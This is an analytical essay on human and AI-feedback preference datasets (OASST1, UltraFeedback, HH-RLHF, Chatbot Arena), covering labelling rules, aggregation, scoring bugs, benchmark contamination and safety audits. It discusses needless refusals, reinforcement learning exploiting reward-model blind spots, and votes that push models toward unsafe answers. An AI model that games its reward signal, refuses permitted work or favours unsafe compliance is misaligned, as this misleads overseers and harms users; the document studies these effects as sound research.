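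### Accuracy comes first

LAION's *Guidelines* define the quality of a reply as how well it follows the guidelines, with "factual accuracy and helpfulness" ahead of everything else. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* uses the same order, so a reply must fulfil the request without factual errors before the other rules count. A warm reply with a mistake should therefore rank below an accurate but cold one.

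Under the guidelines, rankers should also penalise missing warnings, poor formatting and padding. They should rank a reply that admits not knowing the answer below a correct reply but above an incorrect one. Anthropic's reward model had sometimes got this order wrong.

LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* told volunteers to skip a reply if they couldn't tell whether it was accurate. The rule is sensible, but it leaves replies on obscure topics to whoever feels confident enough to judge them. Rankers could mark every reply in a set as factually incorrect and still put them in order, so the top-ranked reply may only be the least bad.

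### Two viewpoints, neither of them the assistant's

LAION told volunteers that when a user asks for the assistant's opinion, they should "bring up at least 2 common viewpoints" and not present them as the assistant's own. If the user insists, volunteers should explain that by default the assistant has no personal opinions and can only try to emulate other people's. LAION also told them not to hide facts to promote a particular narrative.

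Suppose a user asks whether the assistant thinks cities should ban cars from their centres. A volunteer could describe residents who want cleaner air and shopkeepers who fear losing customers. This answer satisfies the rule but leaves out the disabled driver who needs to park near the door. The rule sets a minimum number of viewpoints but gives no way to choose them, and the word "common" favours views the volunteer has already heard.

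The rule also covers only questions about the assistant's opinion. It would not help with the letter against the housing plan, where the task is to leave one viewpoint intact without adding a second.

LAION asked raters to set aside their own beliefs as well. If the user wanted an opinion and the reply broke no rules, raters were not supposed to mark it down because they disagreed with it. This instruction may have made OASST1 fairer to unpopular opinions, but to the extent that volunteers followed it, their rankings contain little information about their own values and opinions. PRISM's participants, by contrast, rated answers by their own preferences.

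Kilcher and colleagues tested the political leaning of a model trained on the data, sampling several answers to each question and taking the majority answer. They found the model "more balanced and varied" than ChatGPT, though they called the results very preliminary. The tests can't separate the effect of the two-viewpoint rule from that of the volunteers' own politics or the model's pretraining. Balanced multiple-choice answers also don't show that a model would explain two views fairly when asked.

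### Tone and risk

Under the short tone rules, volunteers writing as the assistant should stay polite even to a rude user, be friendly and approachable unless the user asks for something else, and keep the assistant's style and tone consistent. They have to decide for themselves how a consistently friendly assistant should sound to someone in mourning.

For risky subjects, the project borrowed the idea of informed consent. Kilcher and colleagues wanted the assistant to explain the dangers and its own limitations rather than turn down whole categories of request, and to refuse only illegal or highly inappropriate requests.

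LAION's *Examples* show how this might work. A user with a broken leg asks how to make a cast, and the assistant expresses sympathy, urges the user to see a doctor and offers to help in the meantime. Another user wants to try fractal wood burning, which sends a high-voltage current through wood. The assistant warns that one slip could be fatal and recommends safer ways to make a similar pattern, rather than giving the steps for fractal burning.

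In the most delicate example, the assistant answers the same question differently depending on what the user said earlier. When a user opens a conversation by asking which European countries offer assisted suicide, the assistant lists them. If the user has already asked what to do about feeling worthless, it withholds the list, says that it is worried, and offers the number of a crisis line.

LAION discouraged the kind of red-teaming Anthropic had asked for. It told volunteers not to attempt jailbreaks or write prompts that leave the assistant "with no other choice but to refuse". If the volunteers complied, OASST1 should contain many borderline questions and few requests for help with murder. Such data is more useful for teaching a model to avoid needless refusals than for teaching it to refuse well when it must.

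### A narrow kind of harmless

Labellers rated messages on five scales, each with five points. One ran from "violent" to "harmless", and its explanation covers only whether a message describes explicit violence, or glorifies, encourages or downplays it. A calm, polite reply recommending ten times the safe dose of a painkiller would count as perfectly harmless on this scale.

Other parts of the form covered some of what the scale omitted. Volunteers could tag hate speech, sexual content and personal information, and dangerous medical advice should have received a low quality rating for its inaccuracy. But the "harmless" scores are not a general measure of safety. Anthropic, by contrast, had let workers count a factual error about vital information as harmful.

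The names in the published files add to the confusion. In a sample record from the later release, the violence scale is labeled "violence", but the scale from rude to polite seems to be labeled "toxicity", since that is the only remaining score. A researcher who didn't know this could easily mistake a rating of politeness for a rating of abuse.

### The progress bar

In its guidelines, LAION tells volunteers to keep replies concise and not overload users with information, but also to include further details that expand on the request. It tells rankers to ignore length and to penalise superfluous detail.

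On the website, however, the developers added a progress bar below the box where volunteers typed their replies, "to incentivize longer messages", as Kilcher and colleagues put it. They probably wanted to discourage one-line answers, which are a problem when people work for free. But the bar may have influenced volunteers more than the guidelines did, because they saw it every time they wrote a reply and may have read the guidelines only once.

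Even if rankers had followed the length rule perfectly, the bar could have made the replies longer, and a model fine-tuned on them would then learn to write longer replies too.

### How three rankings became one

Volunteers often ranked the same replies differently. Kilcher and colleagues combined these rankings with ranked pairs, a voting method that the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987. For each pair of replies, the method counts how many voters prefer one to the other. It then accepts these pairwise results one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and skips any that would create a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

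In their example, two volunteers rank three replies A, B, C, and a third ranks them B, A, C.

| Result | Volunteers in favour | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 3 | Accepts it |
| B over C | 3 | Accepts it |
| A over B | 2 | Accepts it |
| B over A | 1 | Skips it, because A is already above B |

The method builds the final order by repeatedly taking the reply that no remaining reply beats. The result is A, then B, then C, the same order it would have produced if all three volunteers had agreed, so the ranking doesn't show that the third volunteer preferred B to A.

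Reward-model training then breaks the merged ranking into pairs: A over B, A over C and B over C. The volunteers split two to one on the first pair and agreed on the other two, but all three pairs enter the loss in the same way.

With the published settings, ranked pairs usually reduced to a majority vote, because three people were ranking only two replies. The merged ranking doesn't show whether that vote was unanimous or split two to one.

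The published ratings also don't show how much raters disagreed. The sample record from OpenAssistant gives one rank for each reply, an average for each scale, and the number of raters. Its average quality score is 0.416, from three people. If the scale's five points are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, that average could come from ratings of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5, which nearly agree, or from 0, 0.25 and 1, which differ widely.

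Merging the volunteers' rankings was reasonable for a team that wanted to train a single assistant, and Kilcher and colleagues explained that they couldn't rely on individual rankers because human preferences vary so much. But researchers who want to study that variation can't recover it from the merged ranks.

### Who volunteered?

The best-known description of the contributors comes from a Google form that the project announced on its Discord server, a chat forum for contributors. The form drew 270 responses, equivalent to about 2% of the volunteers. Among respondents, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26.

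An early version of the paper acknowledged that this favoured people who used Discord and were active around the time of the announcement, and that limited English might have put others off. That matters because Spanish speakers wrote a large share of the messages. The percentages describe the project's most engaged members better than they describe all 13,500 volunteers. The survey also asked about country of origin but not ethnicity or nationality.

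Still, the bias may be less damaging than it seems, because a small number of power users wrote a significant proportion of the dataset, and heavy contributors were probably more likely than casual ones to be on Discord. If so, the survey may describe the person who wrote a typical message better than it describes the typical volunteer. Confirming this would require linking survey responses to contributions.

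Kilcher and colleagues warned that the data overrepresents the values and interests of these heavy contributors. They also thought that some users might have entered text by automated means. So influence over the data was not necessarily spread much more widely among OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers than among Anthropic's workers, about 20 of whom produced most of the data. But OpenAssistant did have many more people who contributed small amounts, and its volunteers worked in more languages.

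About 96% of respondents were glad to have contributed to the project, but only 59% agreed that the messages they rated or ranked were of really high quality. People who had left in frustration were unlikely to answer either question.

### Why reinforcement learning helped unevenly

The volunteers' demonstrations worked well. In an early test, Kilcher and colleagues asked people to compare answers from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo with those from Pythia-12B, a small open model fine-tuned on the new data. Leaving out ties, Pythia won 48.3% of 5,889 comparisons. The test measured which answers people liked, not whether they were correct.

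The gains from reinforcement learning were less consistent, probably partly because the volunteers had mostly ranked replies written by other volunteers instead of replies generated by a model. OpenAssistant had originally planned to follow InstructGPT by sampling several completions from a model for each prompt and asking volunteers to rank them.

The reward model therefore learned from differences between human writers and then had to score a machine's writing. For example, if careless volunteers make spelling mistakes and careful ones don't, a reward model can learn that misspelled replies tend to be worse, which helps it rank the volunteers' replies. But a chat model rarely misspells anything, even when it invents facts. The reward model has been trained on few examples of that kind of error, and reinforcement learning will push the chat model towards whatever errors the reward model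 doesn't penalize.

These experiments didn't test the volunteers' rankings alone, though. As heise online's *OpenAssistant* reported, the project also used other datasets for reinforcement learning, including Anthropic's human-feedback data. Its supervised models were trained on mixed data too. OASST1 supplied only about a third of the training examples for one version of Falcon-40B.

### After the volunteers left

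In October 2023, Kilcher announced that the project was shutting down. According to Willison, in *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the dataset a success because others had trained models on it, but could no longer justify the effort of running and moderating the website.

A second release, OASST2, includes everything collected up to 5 November 2023. It has 208,584 messages in 70,642 trees, of which 13,854 are finished. English and Spanish account for more than two thirds of the messages in the finished trees, while Bengali and Swedish have one message each.

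The public chat service is offline, but LAION's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that the models and data remain available. The data's Apache 2.0 licence allows developers to train on the volunteers' conversations, including for commercial use, without asking permission.

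## What does UltraFeedback score, and where did harmlessness go?

UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of human annotators to grade other models' answers, a practice called AI feedback. Cui and colleagues, based mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wanted a larger and more varied dataset than they could afford to have people label. GPT-4 graded how well each answer followed instructions and how truthful, honest and helpful it was, but not how harmless it was.

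### Six sources of prompts

The team took 63,967 instructions from six existing collections. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, later trained models on each source separately and counted its prompts:

| Source | Prompts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 20,939 | Standard language tasks, such as classifying or translating a text |
| ShareGPT | 19,948 | Conversations that ChatGPT users posted online |
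| Evol-Instruct | 10,000 | Instructions that a model rewrote to make them harder |
| UltraChat | 9,929 | Dialogues that GPT-3.5 generated |
| FalseQA | 2,339 | Questions with a false premise |
| TruthfulQA | 811 | Questions that invite a common misconception |

Only the ShareGPT prompts, just under a third of the total, come from people using a chatbot for their own purposes. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the prompts by task and classed 49% as information seeking, which covers requests for facts, explanations and summaries. Every UltraFeedback example is a single question and answer, so the dataset has no direct evidence on how a conversation should develop.

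### Seventeen models under different orders

For each prompt, Cui and colleagues picked four models at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Google's Bard to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family because a large and a small Llama write in a similar style but differ in quality. If every Llama answer were bad, a reward model could learn to penalize the Llama style instead of the mistakes.

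The team also gave each model a principle to follow in its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the user's message. They wrote one principle of each type and had GPT-4 write ten more. One principle was to use words such as "perhaps" when unsure, and another was to end the answer with a percentage showing the model's confidence. The helpfulness principle was to provide content that was "positive, interesting, engaging, educational, and helpful", which could affect an answer's tone as well as its substance.

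UltraFeedback gave these principles to the models that wrote the answers, but not to GPT-4 as grading criteria. Two answers to the same question may therefore differ because one model was told to be engaging and the other to be cautious. This adds variety and may create contrasts the models would rarely have produced on their own. But the user asked for neither style, and GPT-4 had to decide which one served the question better.

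### Four scores for each answer

GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on each of the four aspects. It saw all four answers to a prompt together so that it would hold them to the same standard. Cui and colleagues gave it written criteria for each score and published the instruction-following criteria as an example. Under those criteria, an irrelevant answer gets 1. An answer that achieves the user's goal but ignores a restriction, such as a required format, gets 3, and an answer that complies fully gets 5.

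The paper illustrates this with a user who asks for the general consensus on the best time to take vitamin D supplements. The scores below are for instruction-following only.

| Model | Approximate length | Main advice | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 45 words | Morning or afternoon | 3 |
| GPT-4 | 100 words | With a meal that contains fat, perhaps in the morning | 4 |
| LLaMA2-70B-Chat | 285 words | Morning, after sun exposure, with a meal, or at the same time every day | 5 |
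| UltraLM-13B | 190 words | Morning or early afternoon, with a note on larger weekly doses | 5 |

GPT-4 criticised both the Falcon answer and its own for lacking detail about the factors that affect timing, though the user had asked for the consensus, not a list of factors. The Llama answer opens with a greeting and offers four suggestions without choosing between them, which is arguably a worse response to that question. The UltraLM answer recommends the morning because the body makes more vitamin D in sunlight at that time, which is a poor reason to take a pill in the morning.

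Cui and colleagues did not print the other scores for this prompt, so GPT-4 may have penalised that reasoning under truthfulness. They commented that GPT-4 had "accurately" pointed out the missing detail. A single case can't establish that GPT-4 generally prefers longer answers, but here it gave credit for detail under a heading meant to measure something else.

The team also asked GPT-4 to explain its scores, on the theory that a model judges better if it reasons first. But in the vitamin D example, the scores appear above the explanations. If GPT-4 wrote them in that order, an explanation could not have influenced the score above it.

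### What an average hides

Developers who want to train on these scores usually need a single number for each answer, and the simplest choice is the average of the four aspects. Consider two answers to the same prompt:

| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

UltraFeedback rates an answer's truthfulness (whether its facts are right) separately from its honesty (whether it expresses uncertainty where it should). Averaging the scores can hide a difference in honesty. For example, an answer that is more accurate but overconfident can get the same average as one that has a few mistakes but is clearer about its limits.

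Suppose GPT-4 had given A a 4 for helpfulness. A's average would rise to 4.25, making it the chosen answer even though B is still more honest. DPO would then make A more likely relative to B, despite A's overconfidence. A developer who cared most about honesty would have chosen B. Weighting the aspects equally is also a value judgement, since it counts a point of honesty as much as a point of instruction-following.

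Averaging separate scores seems to work at least as well as asking for one overall score. Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets by training the same 13-billion-parameter model on each with DPO. Before this training, the model averaged 56.8 across their benchmarks. Its average rose to 58.1 with HH-RLHF, 60.3 with UltraFeedback's overall scores, and 61.0 with UltraFeedback's averaged scores, the best result.

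### From twenty numbers to one label

The overall scores come from a second round of grading. GPT-4 looked at each answer alone, wrote teacher-style advice on how to improve it, and then rated its overall quality from 1 to 10. Each prompt therefore has 20 scores, because each of its four answers has four aspect scores and one overall score.

DPO needs only a chosen and a rejected answer for each prompt. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) at Hugging Face produced the best-known binarized version of UltraFeedback. They used the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and a random pick from the other three as the rejected one. They didn't always reject the worst answer because random selection gave more varied and more difficult comparisons.

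Four answers form six pairs, but this method keeps only one and discards the size of the gap between its two scores. When Cui and colleagues trained their own reward model, they used about 340,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, 89% of all possible pairs, and included the score gaps in its training.

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the simpler, binarized version, scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, while Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 6.86. But GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also grades MT-Bench, so Zephyr could have gained partly by learning GPT-4's preferences. Researchers still use the binarized data, which has about 61,100 training pairs and 2,000 test pairs. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) is a recent example.

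### Bad answers with perfect scores

Argilla, a company that makes tools for checking data, found a serious error in the overall scores while preparing its chat model, Notus. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by score and noticed that some of the highest-rated ones were bad. These answers had scores of 10 out of 10, even though GPT-4's written criticism of them was highly negative. Argilla identified hundreds of cases, reported the bug, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

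No other answer can score higher than one wrongly given a 10, so the error put some of the worst answers in the chosen column. But 2,000 examples would affect at most about 3% of the prompts.

Argilla avoided the faulty numbers by choosing answers according to their average aspect score. This changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts, far more than the bug can explain. GPT-4 had apparently ranked the answers quite differently in its two rounds of grading, though ties probably account for some of the changes. The two rounds were still related, since unrelated rounds would have picked the same winner out of four only a quarter of the time.

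The size of the change also helps settle a disagreement about how Zephyr's data was made. Tunstall and colleagues wrote that they chose the answer with the highest mean score, but Argilla found that they had used the overall score from the critique. If they had already averaged the aspect scores, averaging them again should have changed few winners apart from ties.

Changing the preference data made little difference to the finished model's benchmark scores. Argilla trained Notus with the Zephyr recipe and changed only the preference data. Notus scored 7.30 on MT-Bench, against Zephyr's 7.34. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, Notus won 91.4% of the time and Zephyr 90.6%. That 0.8-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty of about one percentage point that Tunstall and colleagues reported for Zephyr's result.

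Argilla replaced half of the chosen answers, and the benchmark scores barely changed. Both versions may teach models roughly the same thing, because the best answer by either measure is usually better than a random alternative, or the benchmarks may be too coarse to detect the difference. Either way, a good benchmark score is weak evidence that a dataset's individual labels are right.

### Test questions in the training data

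Using TruthfulQA as a source of prompts created another problem. It is also a benchmark, so models trained on UltraFeedback had already seen questions that researchers would later use to test them. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, Hugging Face user natolambert, from the Allen Institute for AI, reported this to the organisers of a public leaderboard and warned that it probably inflated the results of models such as Zephyr. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) describes another family of models trained on UltraFeedback and leaves out their TruthfulQA results for this reason.

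Cui and colleagues had looked for overlap with three other test sets and removed 48 examples. They advised researchers to check any further benchmarks themselves. Argilla admitted that it had trained Notus without knowing about the TruthfulQA prompts and promised to remove them from future releases.

Ivison and colleagues used a cleaned Argilla release without the TruthfulQA prompts, and their model's truthfulness score still rose from 56.6 to 69.3. When they trained only on the 811 TruthfulQA prompts, the score fell slightly to 55.7. The leak made some published scores unreliable, but UltraFeedback evidently raises scores on this benchmark without it.

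### Does GPT-4 judge as people do?

To compare GPT-4 with people, Cui and colleagues gave 400 pairs of answers to three university students, who could choose either answer or declare a tie.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an individual student, on average | 59.7% |
| One student and another | 54.7% to 58.1% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of the students | 68.6% |
| Random choice among the three options | 33% |

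GPT-4 agreed with the students about as often as they agreed with each other. With 400 pairs, the small difference in GPT-4's favour could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 agreed more often with the majority, as one would expect if each student made some idiosyncratic choices that a vote filtered out.

The figures are less reassuring than they look. Only 100 of the 400 pairs came from UltraFeedback, and the rest came from the test sets of three benchmarks. The 33% baseline assumes that a random judge declares a tie a third of the time. If two random judges declared ties only one time in ten, they would agree on about 41% of pairs. The human judges were also only three students, so their agreement with GPT-4 is little evidence of whether it would satisfy people with other backgrounds.

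Some averages were also similar despite large underlying disagreements. Cui and colleagues compared GPT-4's verdicts with the students' majority votes on 266 pairs in which their own models competed against others.

| Benchmark | Wins according to GPT-4 | Wins according to students |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 83.9% | 78.5% |
| Evol-Instruct | 57.1% | 68.1% |
| UltraChat | 61.0% | 46.3% |
| Average | 67.3% | 64.3% |

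The averages differ by only three points because the errors partly cancel. If the students' votes are the standard, GPT-4's results were almost 15 points too high on UltraChat and 11 points too low on Evol-Instruct. The team also asked an expert to check which answers to the reasoning problems were correct, and the results closely matched the students' votes. GPT-4 had marked too few ties and too many losses on those problems.

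Larger human datasets offer another check. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained only on UltraFeedback predicted the choices of Anthropic's crowdworkers 66.7% of the time on helpfulness comparisons. GPT-4's labels therefore capture a good deal of what people mean by a helpful answer. The test left out Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, so it doesn't show whether the labels also capture what people mean by a harmless one.

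### Where harmlessness went

Harmlessness was missing from UltraFeedback before anyone averaged or binarized the scores. None of the six prompt sources focuses on safety, and none of the four aspects measures it. Cui and colleagues acknowledged this in their impact statement: "We did not add safety-oriented conversations intentionally". This could mean that they deliberately left such conversations out, or only that they made no special effort to include them. They warned that models trained on the data might behave badly if a user deliberately provoked them, and they listed safety among their plans for future work. Tunstall and colleagues cautioned that they had trained Zephyr to be helpful and had not considered whether it gave harmful answers.

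Some dangerous requests probably got in anyway, because ShareGPT contains whatever its users typed. Suppose a request asks for an email that will trick an employee into revealing a password. One model writes it and a more cautious model refuses. Under the published criteria for instruction-following, the refusal looks like a failure, and no other score rewards it for preventing harm. GPT-4 might still give the deceptive email a low score, since OpenAI trained it to avoid such tasks, but then the label would depend on GPT-4's training rather than the rating instructions.

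What happens to a model's safety when it trains on this data? Ivison and colleagues measured it with two tests. One counts toxic statements about particular groups, and the other is XSTest, the set of safe and unsafe prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues used. These are the combined scores for their 13-billion-parameter model:

| Preference data | Safety score |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 91.8 |
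| HH-RLHF | 93.1 |
| UltraFeedback, average of aspects | 91.9 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | 92.1 |
| UltraFeedback, ShareGPT prompts only | 87.5 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2023 | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena votes, 2024 | 58.1 |

Training on the full UltraFeedback dataset left safety almost unchanged. The starting model had little room to improve, but it could have become much less safe, as it did when trained on the Chatbot Arena datasets. Those datasets record the votes of people who tried chatbots on a public website, and Ivison and colleagues suggested that the voters tended to prefer more toxic answers. Leaving harmlessness out of a dataset is evidently much less damaging than including labels that work against it.

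The drop to 87.5 fits the idea that refusals tend to be rated below other responses when real users send prompts that are likely to be refused. It was the largest drop among the six sources, but most of the others also lowered the score a little when Ivison and colleagues used them alone. Nobody checked how many of the ShareGPT pairs involved a refusal.

### Do the labels trade safety for helpfulness?

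*Helpful or Safe?*, a 2026 study, argues that UltraFeedback's binarized labels contain a hidden choice between helpfulness and safety. It uses existing reward models to score both answers in each of 500 random pairs. Its argument is that if the labels reflected a universal idea of quality, every reasonable scorer should tend to prefer the chosen answer.

| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
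| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a general reward model | 73.0% |
| ArmoRM-8B, a general reward model | 74.6% |
| A safety score from inside ArmoRM | 45.2% |

The first two results are ordinary. When Djuhera and colleagues ran a similar check on five datasets with a different general reward model, the model preferred the chosen answer in only 70–80% of pairs in four of them, including UltraFeedback. The safety result is more surprising, because the scorer preferred the rejected answer in 274 of the 500 pairs. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time.

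The study concludes that the labels are consistent with a particular compromise between helpfulness and safety. That may be true, but other factors could also explain the 45.2%, starting with the prompts.

Most questions about vitamin D, translation or Python have no unsafe answer. If a safety scorer had no systematic preference between two harmless answers, it would agree with the labels about half the time on such prompts. Let s be the share of pairs that do raise a safety issue, and let a be the scorer's rate of agreement with the labels on those pairs. Then

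overall agreement = 0.5 × (1 − s) + a × s

With the left side set to 0.452, the conclusion requires s to be 9.6% if the labels always favoured the less safe answer (a = 0), or 19.2% if they did so in three quarters of cases (a = 0.25). These shares are high for a dataset whose makers did not seek out safety conversations, although the required shares could be lower because of sampling error.

A consistent bias on harmless prompts would explain the result more easily. A long answer contains more statements that a safety scorer might mark down, while GPT-4 appears to rate detailed answers higher, at least in the vitamin D example. A scorer that slightly favors short, cautious answers would then disagree with the labels more than half the time without any real conflict over safety. Repeating the analysis on pairs of similar length would test this, as would restricting it to prompts that people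 had judged risky.

### Does a safety score measure safety?

The number also depends on what ArmoRM's safety score measures. ArmoRM has 19 heads, each of which turns the model's internal representation of an answer into a score for one quality, such as safety or verbosity. Another component sets the weight of each head for a given prompt, and the weighted sum is the general score that agreed with the labels 74.6% of the time. Two of the study's three scorers are therefore parts of the same model. ArmoRM's general score is also a weaker independent check than Skywork's, because the study describes only Skywork, of the two general scorers, as trained without UltraFeedback.

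A head's name doesn't guarantee what it measures. The head labelled "safety" does well where safety is the obvious issue. When comparing a refusal with a compliant response, it scores the refusal higher for 87% of dangerous requests and 95% of offensive ones. On another set of questions that a model should decline, it gets only 60% right. It also scores the better answer higher in 81% of pairs about mathematics, where safety is irrelevant.

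Human ratings of helpfulness show the same overlap. In 200 pairs where one answer was clearly more helpful and the two were otherwise similar, the "safety" head scored the more helpful answer higher 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the "helpfulness" head. Across 1,600 answers from HH-RLHF, the "safety" and "honesty" scores had a correlation of 0.86. These heads seem to respond to general quality as well as to the properties they are named for.

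On 800 pairs from HH-RLHF, the "safety" head matched the human choice 52% of the time, no better than chance. This may reflect a problem with HH-RLHF more than with the head, because even a perfect judge of safety might have struggled to match those labels. The sample mixed helpfulness comparisons with harmlessness ones, and most of the "harmless" answers that Chehbouni and colleagues examined were themselves useless or harmful.

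These results count against a simple reading of the 45.2%, but they also make it more puzzling, because a head that tends to prefer helpful answers and correct mathematics ought to agree with UltraFeedback more than half the time. The 45.2% may come from a different head. *Helpful or Safe?* used one trained on data from BeaverTails, the safety dataset with 14 categories of harm, and that head may be narrower than the one labelled "safety". If so, it could measure safety better on dangerous prompts but less meaningfully on questions about vitamins.

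The rescoring shows that general reward models can largely reproduce UltraFeedback's labels, while a score intended for safety can't. To establish whether GPT-4 preferred unsafe answers, someone would still have to find the prompts in UltraFeedback that ask for something dangerous and count how often the chosen answer provides it.

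## Which features of an answer do the labels reward?

HH-RLHF alone has about 160,000 pairs, too many for anyone to read, and its labels don't record why a crowdworker preferred one answer. Researchers instead look for features that chosen answers tend to share. Most start with a list of features to test, such as length or flattery, so they can't find preferences they didn't think to test for. Movva and colleagues designed a method that generates the list automatically.

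### How to find a preference nobody suspected

The method has four steps:

1. A program turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one answer's numbers from the other's leaves a record of how the two differ.
2. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small neural network, learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using only about four of them for any one pair. A positive value means that answer A has more of the feature, and a negative value means that answer B does.
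3. GPT-5 reads five pairs with large values for a feature and describes what sets the answers apart, for example "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep it only if the model's verdicts correlate with the feature's values.
4. For each feature, a regression estimates how strongly it predicts the annotators' choices:

Pr(A chosen) = σ(a + b × z + c × ℓ)

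Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and the regression estimates a, b and c. Including ℓ holds length constant, so a feature can't look popular just because longer answers have more of it. Movva and colleagues convert each b into a change in win rate. A result of −14% means that having more of the feature than the rival answer, rather than less, lowers an answer's predicted chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points.

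A statistic called AUC measures how well the features predict choices. It is the probability that a randomly picked pair won by answer A gets a higher prediction for A than a randomly picked pair won by answer B, so random guessing scores 0.5. Across five datasets, the features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for reward models fine-tuned on the same data.

HH-RLHF was the exception. Its reward model scored 0.789, but the features scored only 0.587, a gain over guessing 30% as large as the reward model's. The crowdworkers' choices were fairly predictable, but a short list of simple features misses most of what made them predictable.

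The features resemble the reasons people give for their choices. Some annotators for Community Alignment, one of the datasets, explained their choices in writing, and the method did not use these explanations. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

Still, these features correlate with people's choices but haven't been shown to cause them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. In one pair, a beginner asked for help building a website, and the rejected answer began with the environmental impact of being online. Annotators probably disliked the irrelevance of such answers, but a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability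 even when a user asks about it.

Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, so their results are a poor guide to how much annotators valued accuracy.

### Datasets that reward opposite things

The method produced a different list for each dataset. These are some of the larger effects:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
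|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with a violent or illegal request | −14% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| PRISM | Won't express an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9% |
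| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7% |

The other three datasets were Community Alignment, PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference mixture for the Tulu 3 model. UltraFeedback and OASST1 were not among the seven. GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback and volunteers with a long rulebook labelled OASST1, so it is risky to assume that their labels reward the same features as those in the seven.

To compare datasets directly, Movva and colleagues had a language model check 10,000 pairs from each for the same features. Flippant jokes raised an answer's predicted win rate on Reddit and Chatbot Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that stressed harms helped an answer on Reddit and hurt it in Community Alignment.

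The preference for direct advice in HH-RLHF fits the instructions in which Anthropic criticised answers that asked a new dog owner to describe the pets. The result on uncertainty is harder to interpret, because the feature covers both honest replies of "I'm not sure" and replies that dodge the question. Crowdworkers had good reason to reject evasive replies. But Anthropic's reward model had scored admissions of ignorance too low, so crowdworkers may have rejected honest doubt too.

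The two −14% results have opposing effects when a model evades a dangerous request. If a user asks for help with a robbery and the model says that it doesn't understand, the reply should lose support for deflecting and gain it for not engaging. A reward model that learns both patterns may rank the evasive reply above a robbery plan, but it would have little other basis for giving that reply a high score.

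The Chatbot Arena result helps explain why models became less safe when Ivison and colleagues trained them on Arena votes. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model had correctly declined a toxic request, and voters overwhelmingly picked the other model's answer, which was often unsafe.

Movva and colleagues tested whether these votes were responsible by reversing the labels on up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest, then training a reward model on the altered data. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Random guessing would score 25%, so training on the original votes had led the reward model to score unsafe answers above safe ones. Accuracy on the rest of the test, including mathematics and instruction following, did not change significantly.

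This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since only the labels changed. It doesn't establish why people voted as they did, but it identifies a small group of votes that caused much of the harm. Those votes also affect public rankings of chat models. Reversing the labels changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on the Arena's scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Three other ways to audit the data

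Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, asked which human values appear in HH-RLHF. They drew seven categories from academic writing on values, and five researchers sorted 6,501 texts into them:

| Category | Share of texts | Classifier's F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | 0.831 |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.7% | 0.815 |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | 0.813 |
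| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | 0.808 |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | 0.629 |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | 0.649 |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 3.1% | 0.883 |

The last column gives F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, for a program that the team trained to apply the categories to the whole dataset. The score combines how often the program was right when it assigned a category with the share of that category's texts it found.

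The categories often fit what the user wanted better than they fit what the assistant did. In one example from the empathy category, a user with anxiety wants to feel more comfortable around people. The assistant says this sounds like a good goal and asks how it can help. Empathy was appropriate here, but the reply shows little of it.

Obi and colleagues blamed the weak score for empathy on a shortage of examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because justice and rights had about half as many examples and the best score. A question about buying a slave contains obvious clues that it concerns rights, whereas the need for empathy is often only implied. If a program can't reliably recognise conversations that call for empathy, its count of them is only a rough guide to how common they are.

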